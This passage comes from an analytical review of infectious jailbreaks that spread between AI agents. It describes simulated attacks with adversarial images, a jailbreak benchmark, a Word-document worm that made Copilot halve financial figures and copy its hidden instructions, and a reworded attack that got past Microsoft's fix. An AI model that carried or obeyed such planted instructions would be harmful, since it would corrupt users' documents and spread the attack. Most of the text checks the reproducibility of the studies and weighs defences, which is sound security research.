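This matters for multi-agent systems because an infectious attack also arrives inside material an agent handles as part of its job. The comparison isn't exact, since participants chose their targets and methods, and the direct attacks included a category of behaviour with no indirect version. Participants also got immediate feedback and risked nothing by failing, while a real attacker may have to be more careful.

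The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt made models break their rules on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were the most likely to work on other models. Larger or more capable models were not consistently safer. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers agents working on their own, so it doesn't show how often one subverted agent would subvert the next.

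### Filters, image conversion and human approval

The simulated agents run on models without the input and output filters that commercial products usually add, so an open model can be a poor guide to a product. Yang and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer, an older text attack, on open and commercial models. It succeeded on 37.5% to 85% of requests against each of the eight open VLMs, but on none against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, a result they attribute to content moderation. Against Grok-2-Vision, another commercial model, it succeeded on 97.5% of requests.

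Being commercial therefore does not in itself protect a model. The success rate of Yang and colleagues' own attack ranged from 20% on GPT-4.1 to 90% on Grok-2-Vision. A filter for toxic content may also miss an infectious attack, because the attacker's text could be an ordinary-looking function call or a false figure in a report, neither of which such a filter would recognise as harmful.

Several layers of protection seem to stop more attackers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had defences in several steps. Some of the drop may have other causes, since later contest tasks are usually harder in other ways too, and some people give up before reaching them.

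Products also resize and compress images, and an agent that works through screenshots sees a picture scaled to fit a page. Gu and colleagues' attack image still worked after such changes, but they had designed it to withstand them. An attacker who doesn't know how a product alters images has to prepare for many possible changes, which probably weakens the attack. Instructions written in a picture are less fragile because they work as long as the model can read them.

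Human approval can protect against the harm or the spread. If a person has to confirm every payment, an infected agent can request one but can't make it. Stopping the spread is harder, because people would have to block nine transfers in ten, by the same arithmetic as for mixed models, and an attack image may look like any other picture. Having someone approve every image would also remove much of the benefit of using agents.

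### What the attacker has to know

Ma and colleagues give their attacker full access to one agent, which they call "readily achievable in practical deployments". This is plausible for an open network that anyone can join, but less so for a company's internal system, where an attacker would first have to break in or get a malicious image to an agent.

An attacker with access to one agent also learns much less when the models are closed than in the simulations. If the network uses a hosted model, the attacker could send it queries but could not see its weights. They would have to rely on written instructions or on transfer, which the studies of altered images show to be unreliable.

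The simulations therefore assume a stronger attacker than many products face, at least for altered images. This is reasonable for testing a defence, since a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one using the same kind of image. But the infection rates without a defence show what happens when an image works on nearly every agent it reaches, so they are not forecasts for products.

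### Attacks that copy themselves in products

The closest thing to an infectious jailbreak in a real product uses text. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a demonstration in which the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document where a human reader wouldn't notice them. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Microsoft's assistant Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the instructions into the new file. Anything drafted from that file could be infected too, even after the original was gone.

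Måløy needed no model weights and no access to anyone else's assistant. Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching a user's storage for relevant material, much as the retrieval module brings up an attack image. Each new infection required someone to ask for a document, which probably makes the spread slower than in a simulation where agents chat constantly. But the users saw only the report they had asked for, so they had no reason to object.

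Microsoft's attempts to fix the problem show how hard it is to judge a defence by one attack. According to Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Måløy reported it on 6 March 2026 and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In April, a new version of the editing tool blocked his original wording but not a reworded attack. A test with only the original wording would have counted this change as a complete success. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and he got past it within a day.

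OpenAI has found similar behaviour in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's automated attack system discovered instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September 2026 and said that it had seen no effects outside the simulated tools. It plans to train future models not to reproduce such instructions. According to Cross, outside commentators want companies to also limit which agents can write to shared places. Such limits would work even when the training fails, because an agent without write access can't pass the instructions on.

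Hostile instructions on the public web appear fairly crude, but Google found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools. Help Net Security mentions no case in which the instructions copied themselves.

| Case | Carried by | Copied itself | Setting |
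|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' attack | Altered image | Yes | Simulated population |
| DeepKeep's test | Instructions in an image | No | Commercial models |
| Måløy's demonstration | Hidden text in a document | Yes | Released product |
| OpenAI's finding | Instructions in emails and files | Yes | Simulated tools |
| Google's and Forcepoint's scans | Text on web pages | None reported | Public web |

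No public report appears to document an infectious image jailbreak in a deployed system, either as an attack or as a researcher's demonstration. DeepKeep's test showed that instructions in images can affect current models, and Måløy's demonstration showed that instructions in text can copy themselves through a current product. An attack that combined these would also have to get agents to pass on the image itself, or to write its instructions into something that other agents read. Operators might not recognise such an attack, because many logs keep the text of a conversation but not the original images.

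## Repeating the experiments and checking published results

Because the population experiments use open models, anyone with enough computing power should be able to repeat them. But the three main papers report very different speeds for the spread of an undefended attack, and some of their published numbers contradict each other, mostly in ways a reader can find with simple arithmetic.

### What has to stay the same

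A repeat run needs the same models, the same starting memories and the same meetings between agents.

| Setting | What to record | In the published work |
|---|---|---|
| VLM | Exact weights and numerical precision | LLaVA-1.5 7B by default in all three papers |
| Retrieval encoder | Exact weights and picture size | Gu and colleagues specify the large version of CLIP for 224-pixel pictures; the other two settings sections say only "CLIP" |
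| Prompts and roles | Full text | Gu and colleagues print two sets of prompts |
| Pictures | Every album at the start, in order | Gu and colleagues fill albums by random sampling |
| Memory | Sizes, and which item drops out first | Three exchanges and ten pictures by default, oldest first |
| First carriers | How many, and which agents | One in Gu and colleagues' standard runs, four in Ma and colleagues' |
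| Pairing | Who met whom in every round | Random |
| Attack | The image file and the target text | Gu and colleagues average over five target texts |
| Generation | Decoding rule, length limit, batch size | Gu and colleagues use greedy decoding |
| Computer | Software versions, type and number of processors | Wu and colleagues have all agents query one shared model |

Saving the list of pairs fixes the pairings more reliably than saving only a random seed, because a new version of the software may generate different pairs from the same seed.

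Small differences in these settings can change the result, as the slower spread under Gu and colleagues' in-character prompts shows.

Model names can also be ambiguous. Ma and colleagues list Qwen2-VL with eight billion parameters in their settings and seven billion in their results. These are probably the same model, because the "7B" version has slightly over eight billion parameters including its vision encoder. For InternVL2, they cite the technical report on its successor, InternVL 2.5, which also comes in an eight-billion-parameter version. A checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) would identify the exact weights they used.

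The paper doesn't specify three more settings of its rehearsal check: the proportion of clean values that sets the alarm thresholds, the pool of personas, and the model that turns conversations into vectors. All three affect how often the check raises an alarm, so anyone repeating the work would have to find them in the code.

### What the researchers released

Gu and colleagues link to public code, as do Wu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues list an anonymised repository for reviewers, with their code, simulation traces, and scripts that reproduce the measurements and figures. They say in a footnote that the code will become public later. Repositories for anonymous review can expire, so a permanent archive would be safer.

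The traces are especially useful because they let someone recompute a published table in minutes without running a model. If the recomputed number differs from the published one, the error is in the table or the script. With only the code, they would have to rerun the experiment, and a different result may then come from chance, hardware or a forgotten setting.

Anyone checking a result should also note which version of the paper they used. The abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings says that the cure immunises agents before exposure, and the abstract of the freely circulated copy adds that the cure helps infected agents recover. The checks below use the circulated copy, which carries the conference's copyright notice, and the third version of Ma and colleagues' paper.

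### Why greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding may not produce the same text from the same input every time. It always takes the most probable token, but the computer may calculate the probabilities slightly differently on each run.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers for each token, and the order can depend on the type of processor, the software and how many requests it handles at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

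Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of simultaneous requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

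Changing the hardware can affect scores too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of processors and the batch size. With greedy decoding and a common low-precision number format, the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9%. Reasoning models write long answers, which have more room to diverge than the short chats in the standard test system.

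But an undefended run of the usual length with 128 agents involves about 12,300 calls. If one call in a thousand produced different text, a repeat would contain about twelve changes, and each could affect later chats through the agents' histories.

These changes matter little to an undefended attack if the image works well, because agents retrieve it whatever plans they write. They matter more in a defended run. If an infected agent's rehearsals score just below the alarm threshold, a few different words could raise the score enough for the agent to keep the attack image. Researchers should therefore save the text the models wrote as well as the settings.

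### Two speeds for the same attack

Gu et al. and Wu et al. both tested an attack image with a six-pixel border on LLaVA-1.5 agents that chat in character, with the default memory sizes and no defence. By round 16, the cumulative infection rate was about 89% among Gu et al.'s 256 agents, but only 43.75% among Wu et al.'s 128 agents.

The infection rate should have been higher in the smaller population, because one carrier is a larger share of 128 agents than of 256. For an ideal attack image, the recurrence gives 83% infected at round 16 with 256 agents and 94% with 128. With 128 agents, it passes 44% at about round 11, so Wu and colleagues' outbreak reached that level roughly five rounds later than the recurrence predicts.

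Ma and colleagues' undefended runs are closer to the theory. They began with four carriers among 128 agents, for which the recurrence gives 51% at round 8 and 64% at round 9. Their cumulative rates at round 8 were between 58% and 65%.

Bad luck could explain the delay, because the image does not spread while the first carrier keeps drawing the role of answerer. Under the assumptions of the recurrence, an outbreak that starts from a single carrier falls five or more rounds behind in about one run in forty. Wu and colleagues' other undefended runs were also late, by roughly three to six rounds. Such repeated delays are very unlikely if each run had its own pairings, but if all the runs used the same pairings, one unlucky draw could have delayed them all.

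The attack image may also have been weaker. If carriers had passed it on at only 64% of their opportunities, the recurrence would give 43.5% at round 16 and 92% at round 24. An ideal image that started late would have reached 99% by round 24. The published figure of 96% lies between these two, so a weaker image and a late start may both have contributed.

The cause affects how to read the results for Cowpox, Wu and colleagues' spreading cure. A late start shifts the whole curve later but hardly changes how well the cure competes with the attack image, whereas a weak attack image makes it easier for the cure to catch up. To find out which happened, someone could release both papers' attack images into the same population of 128 agents, using the same twenty sets of pairings.

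The gap is also much larger than the differences of up to seven points between Gu and colleagues' own tables.

### Two sets of results for Cowpox

Researchers who propose a new defence usually run older defences themselves for comparison. The table below compares Wu and colleagues' results for Cowpox with Ma and colleagues' results. Both groups used LLaVA-1.5 and an attack that makes slight changes across the whole picture, and both set the same maximum size for those changes. The ranges cover Wu and colleagues' two ways of making a cure.

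| Measure | Wu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Highest current rate | 69–71% | 41% |
| Current rate at round 16 | 30–32% | 20% |
| Cumulative rate at round 24 | 77–78% | 87% |
| First round with a cumulative rate of at least 85% | 29–30 | 20 |

In Ma and colleagues' run, the outbreak came sooner but had a lower peak. Their four initial carriers explain part of the difference in timing. With an ideal attack image, starting with four carriers instead of one speeds up the outbreak by about three and a half rounds. The gap in the last row is nine or ten rounds, and Wu and colleagues' late start could account for most of the rest.

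The initial carriers don't explain the lower peak, since adding more hardly changed the peak's height in Wu and colleagues' tests, but using sixteen guarded agents instead of four lowered it to about 40%. Ma and colleagues don't state how many guarded agents or which kind of cure they used, so their run may have had a stronger version of the defence. Alternatively, the attack image may have reached a guarded agent early.

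This run was also unusually good for Cowpox. Ma and colleagues report peaks of 74% on InternVL2 and 83% on Qwen2-VL, and with both models every agent misbehaved at some point. A new paper would make a more convincing comparison if it first reproduced the older paper's main result in its original setting, then changed one thing at a time.

### Figures that contradict each other

The current infection rate can't exceed the cumulative rate for the same round, because an agent that shows the attacker's text in round 16 has shown it at least once by then. For the six-pixel border without a defence, Wu and colleagues report a current rate of 60.94% and a cumulative rate of 43.75% at round 16, which correspond to 78 and 56 of the 128 agents.

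The current rate is probably wrong, because the cumulative rate fits the later figures in its row, which pass 85% at round 21 and reach 96.09% at round 24. The same impossible pair appears in the undefended row for the stronger of the two whole-picture attacks, and the two rows differ only in the highest current rate. A defended row for that attack also breaks the rule, but by only two agents.

Another row gives a cumulative rate of 85.94% at round 24 but lists round 25 as the first at or above 85%. If the round 24 figure is right, the first such round must be 24 or earlier. The two columns may number the rounds differently.

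Rates in a single run with 128 agents have to be multiples of 1/128, or 0.78125%. Of the 84 rates in Wu and colleagues' main table, 83 fit this pattern, allowing for rounding. The exception, 98.84%, is probably a typo for 98.44%, which is 126 agents. Some fractions are also rounded inconsistently. For example, 39 agents appears as both 30.46% and 30.47%. A script would normally round the same number consistently, so someone probably typed at least part of the table by hand.

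Ma and colleagues' comparison of models has a similar exception, 67.14%, where 86 of 128 agents would give 67.19%. The pattern also shows a mistake in one of their formulas. The printed formula adds up the questioners and answerers who misbehave and divides by half the population, so the current rate would be 200% if every agent misbehaved. But dividing a whole number of agents by 64 can't give the published rate of 19.53%, which is 25 of 128. The software therefore seems to have divided by the whole population, with the mistake only in the printed formula.

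Readers can check detector scores in the same way. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the one-persona version of the rehearsal check, Ma and colleagues report a precision of 29.19%, a recall of 25.42% and an F1 of 21.17%, but the F1 calculated from that precision and recall is 27.2%. The other figures in the row agree with each other, so the reported F1 is probably a typing error, and it concerns a version that nobody would use. Similar arithmetic revealed a more important mismatch in the detector test, where the stated share of infected agents is 70% but the results imply 30%.

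None of the published scores for picture variety exceeds 100%, although a defended population could by chance be slightly more varied than the clean one and score higher. On InstructBLIP, for example, the rehearsal method scores 99.34% at round 4 and exactly 100.00% at each later round in the table. The software may have capped the score at 100%, although the published formula has no cap. If so, "100%" means "at least as varied as the clean population", and the scores would not show any increase in variety over that population.

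### Rows that repeat

In Ma and colleagues' comparison of models, InternVL2 and InstructBLIP have identical results both without a defence and with Cowpox. Nineteen numbers match, including infection rates at several rounds and the rounds at which those rates crossed certain levels.

Both populations may have used the same seed and therefore the same pairings. If the attack image had worked perfectly on both models, each agent would have become infected in the same round in both populations. But without a defence, the current rate was 91.41% at round 16 and 87.50% at round 24, so 11 agents behaved normally in the first of those rounds and 16 in the second. For both populations to have these rates, the attack would have to fail on exactly the same number of agents with two different VLMs in both rounds.

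A copying error seems more likely, because the two models have different variety scores elsewhere in the paper. By round 64, the undefended population had kept 14% of its normal variety on InternVL2 and 64% on InstructBLIP.

The paper contains another sign of copying. Two tables report how much the conversations varied in meaning in what should be the same Cowpox run on LLaVA-1.5. The first three values agree, but at rounds 32 and 64 one table has 0.49 and 0.32 while the other has 0.55 and 0.46. The values 0.55 and 0.46 match those in the next row, for Ma and colleagues' own method.

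The traces could show why the rows for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP match. If the two logs contain different answers but give the same nineteen numbers, the match is a strange coincidence. If one log gives different numbers, somebody copied a row. Whatever the explanation, readers should count the matching rows as one test, because they are not independent evidence about two models.

Repeated values in published results can also have a legitimate explanation. Ma and colleagues tested their method against eight versions of the attack, but the measures of variety and meaning take only two sets of values, one shared by six versions and the other by two. If every agent deletes the attack image before its first chat and the pairings are the same, the rest of the run should be the same whichever image the attacker used.

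But that doesn't explain everything. The six-pixel and twelve-pixel borders share a set of values, although seven agents misbehaved in the first case and none in the second. The undefended and Cowpox rows for these two borders also match in the table on variety, even though their infection rates differ, which again suggests copying.

Most of these errors affect the comparisons more than the main claim for the rehearsal method, that infection stayed at or near zero. But copying would not be visible in a row of zeros, so checking that claim requires recomputing the infection rates from the traces.

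### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Agents in a run infect one another, so a run with 128 agents does not provide 128 independent observations. For a rate of 43.75%, the usual formula, which assumes independence, would give a margin of error of about ±9 points, but the real uncertainty is much larger.

Most of the variation between runs comes from the first few rounds. If a single agent starts with an ideal attack image, the average number of carriers after three rounds is about 3.4. One run in eight still has only one carrier, because that agent answered all three times, and one run in 128 has eight. These early differences typically shift the rest of the curve a round or two earlier or later.

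A shift of two rounds can greatly change a published figure. With 128 agents, the recurrence gives an infection rate of 25% at round 9, 46% at round 11 and 70% at round 13. A defence that does nothing could therefore appear to halve the infection rate if it is tested only once and the attacker is unlucky in that run.

Nearly all of the rates Wu and colleagues report are multiples of 1/128, so their main results probably come from single runs. An average of five runs would usually fall between those multiples. Gu and colleagues average over five target texts, which evens out differences between attack images. But if those runs all used the same agent pairings, the averages still reflect the chance effects of that one set of pairings.

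Suppose the infection rate at a given round varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of five runs would have a margin of error of about ±25 points, and the average of twenty about ±9. Researchers can compare defences more precisely with the same number of runs by testing each defence on the same sets of pairings and comparing the results within each set. They can also start with more carriers, which reduces the effect of chance in the early rounds, but the experiment then no longer tests whether one compromised agent is enough to start an outbreak.

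For a strong defence, the main result may be that no outbreak occurred. If the chance of an outbreak is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works well when $n$ is large.

| Runs without an outbreak | Highest outbreak probability consistent with them (95% confidence) |
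|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ma and colleagues saw no large outbreak under any of their eight versions of the attack. If those runs were independent, the results would still be consistent with an outbreak probability of up to 31%. If the runs shared their pairings, the upper limit would be even higher. The true probability may well be tiny, because the defence has a plausible mechanism and usually catches the image at once. But lowering the limit to 5% by testing alone would take 60 independent runs without an outbreak, or about 3.7 million model calls at roughly 61,000 per run.

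The limit also applies only to the attacks and settings tested. Even if one attack image fails in all 300 runs, another may still succeed.

### A reporting checklist

Guidance on reporting is easy to find, but researchers often don't follow it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results and were hard to replicate. The NeurIPS conference uses a checklist to ask authors what their error bars measure and how much computing they used, including for failed experiments. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release code and models in their checklist for adversarial images.

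Applied to populations of agents, this guidance would lead to a list like the following:

- Give checksums for the VLM, the retrieval encoder and the attack images.
- Publish the prompts, roles, starting albums and pairings.
- State how many agents carry the attack image at the start and how many run the defence.
- Define each infection rate, including what it divides by and whether the cumulative rate includes the current round.
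- Report the number of independent runs, what changed between them and the result of each one.
- Include a run with the defence switched on and no attack, to measure false alarms and lost pictures.
- State the attacker's knowledge and budget, and the judge's error rates.
- For an older defence, say whether the original result could be reproduced.
- Generate the tables from the traces with a script, and publish both.

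The last item would have prevented most of the contradictions above, and it costs almost nothing once the traces exist.

### Whether to release attack images

An attack image is part of the evidence for a defence. Without the original file, another team has to prepare its own image, and then can't tell whether a better or worse result is due to the defence or the image. The two speeds of the undefended attack are an example of this problem.

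Releasing an image prepared for LLaVA-1.5 also seems to carry limited risk. Altered images rarely work on unrelated models, and few products are likely to rely on a small VLM from 2023. Withholding the images gives less protection when the code for making them is public, as it is for Gu and colleagues' attack.

A finished adversarial image saves an attacker the computing and skill needed to make one. It may work on close relatives of the original model, and its spread depends on CLIP, which a product could use alongside a newer VLM. Once public, the image also remains available for use against vulnerable systems built later. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method and code could enable users to subvert nearly all the agents in a system, but they present the work as a warning that should lead to better defences.

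Wu and colleagues say that their defence introduces no new threats. This is broadly fair, but their adaptive test used the cure as the starting point for a second attack, so releasing a cure also gives attackers some help.

One compromise is to publish images that make agents write a harmless nonsense sentence. These would test the rehearsal method well, because it detects repetition, but they wouldn't test Cowpox, whose guarded agents check for harmful answers and would probably ignore the sentence. The images would still spread from agent to agent, so an attacker could learn from them.

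Another option is to publish the traces and checksums openly and give the attack images only to researchers who apply for them. Anyone could then recompute the tables, and approved teams could repeat the live runs with the original files. But somebody has to judge the applications and keep the archive running for years, which is hard for a small academic group. Full release is probably justified for images tied to old open models. The case for restricting access is stronger for an image that works on a current product or on many models.
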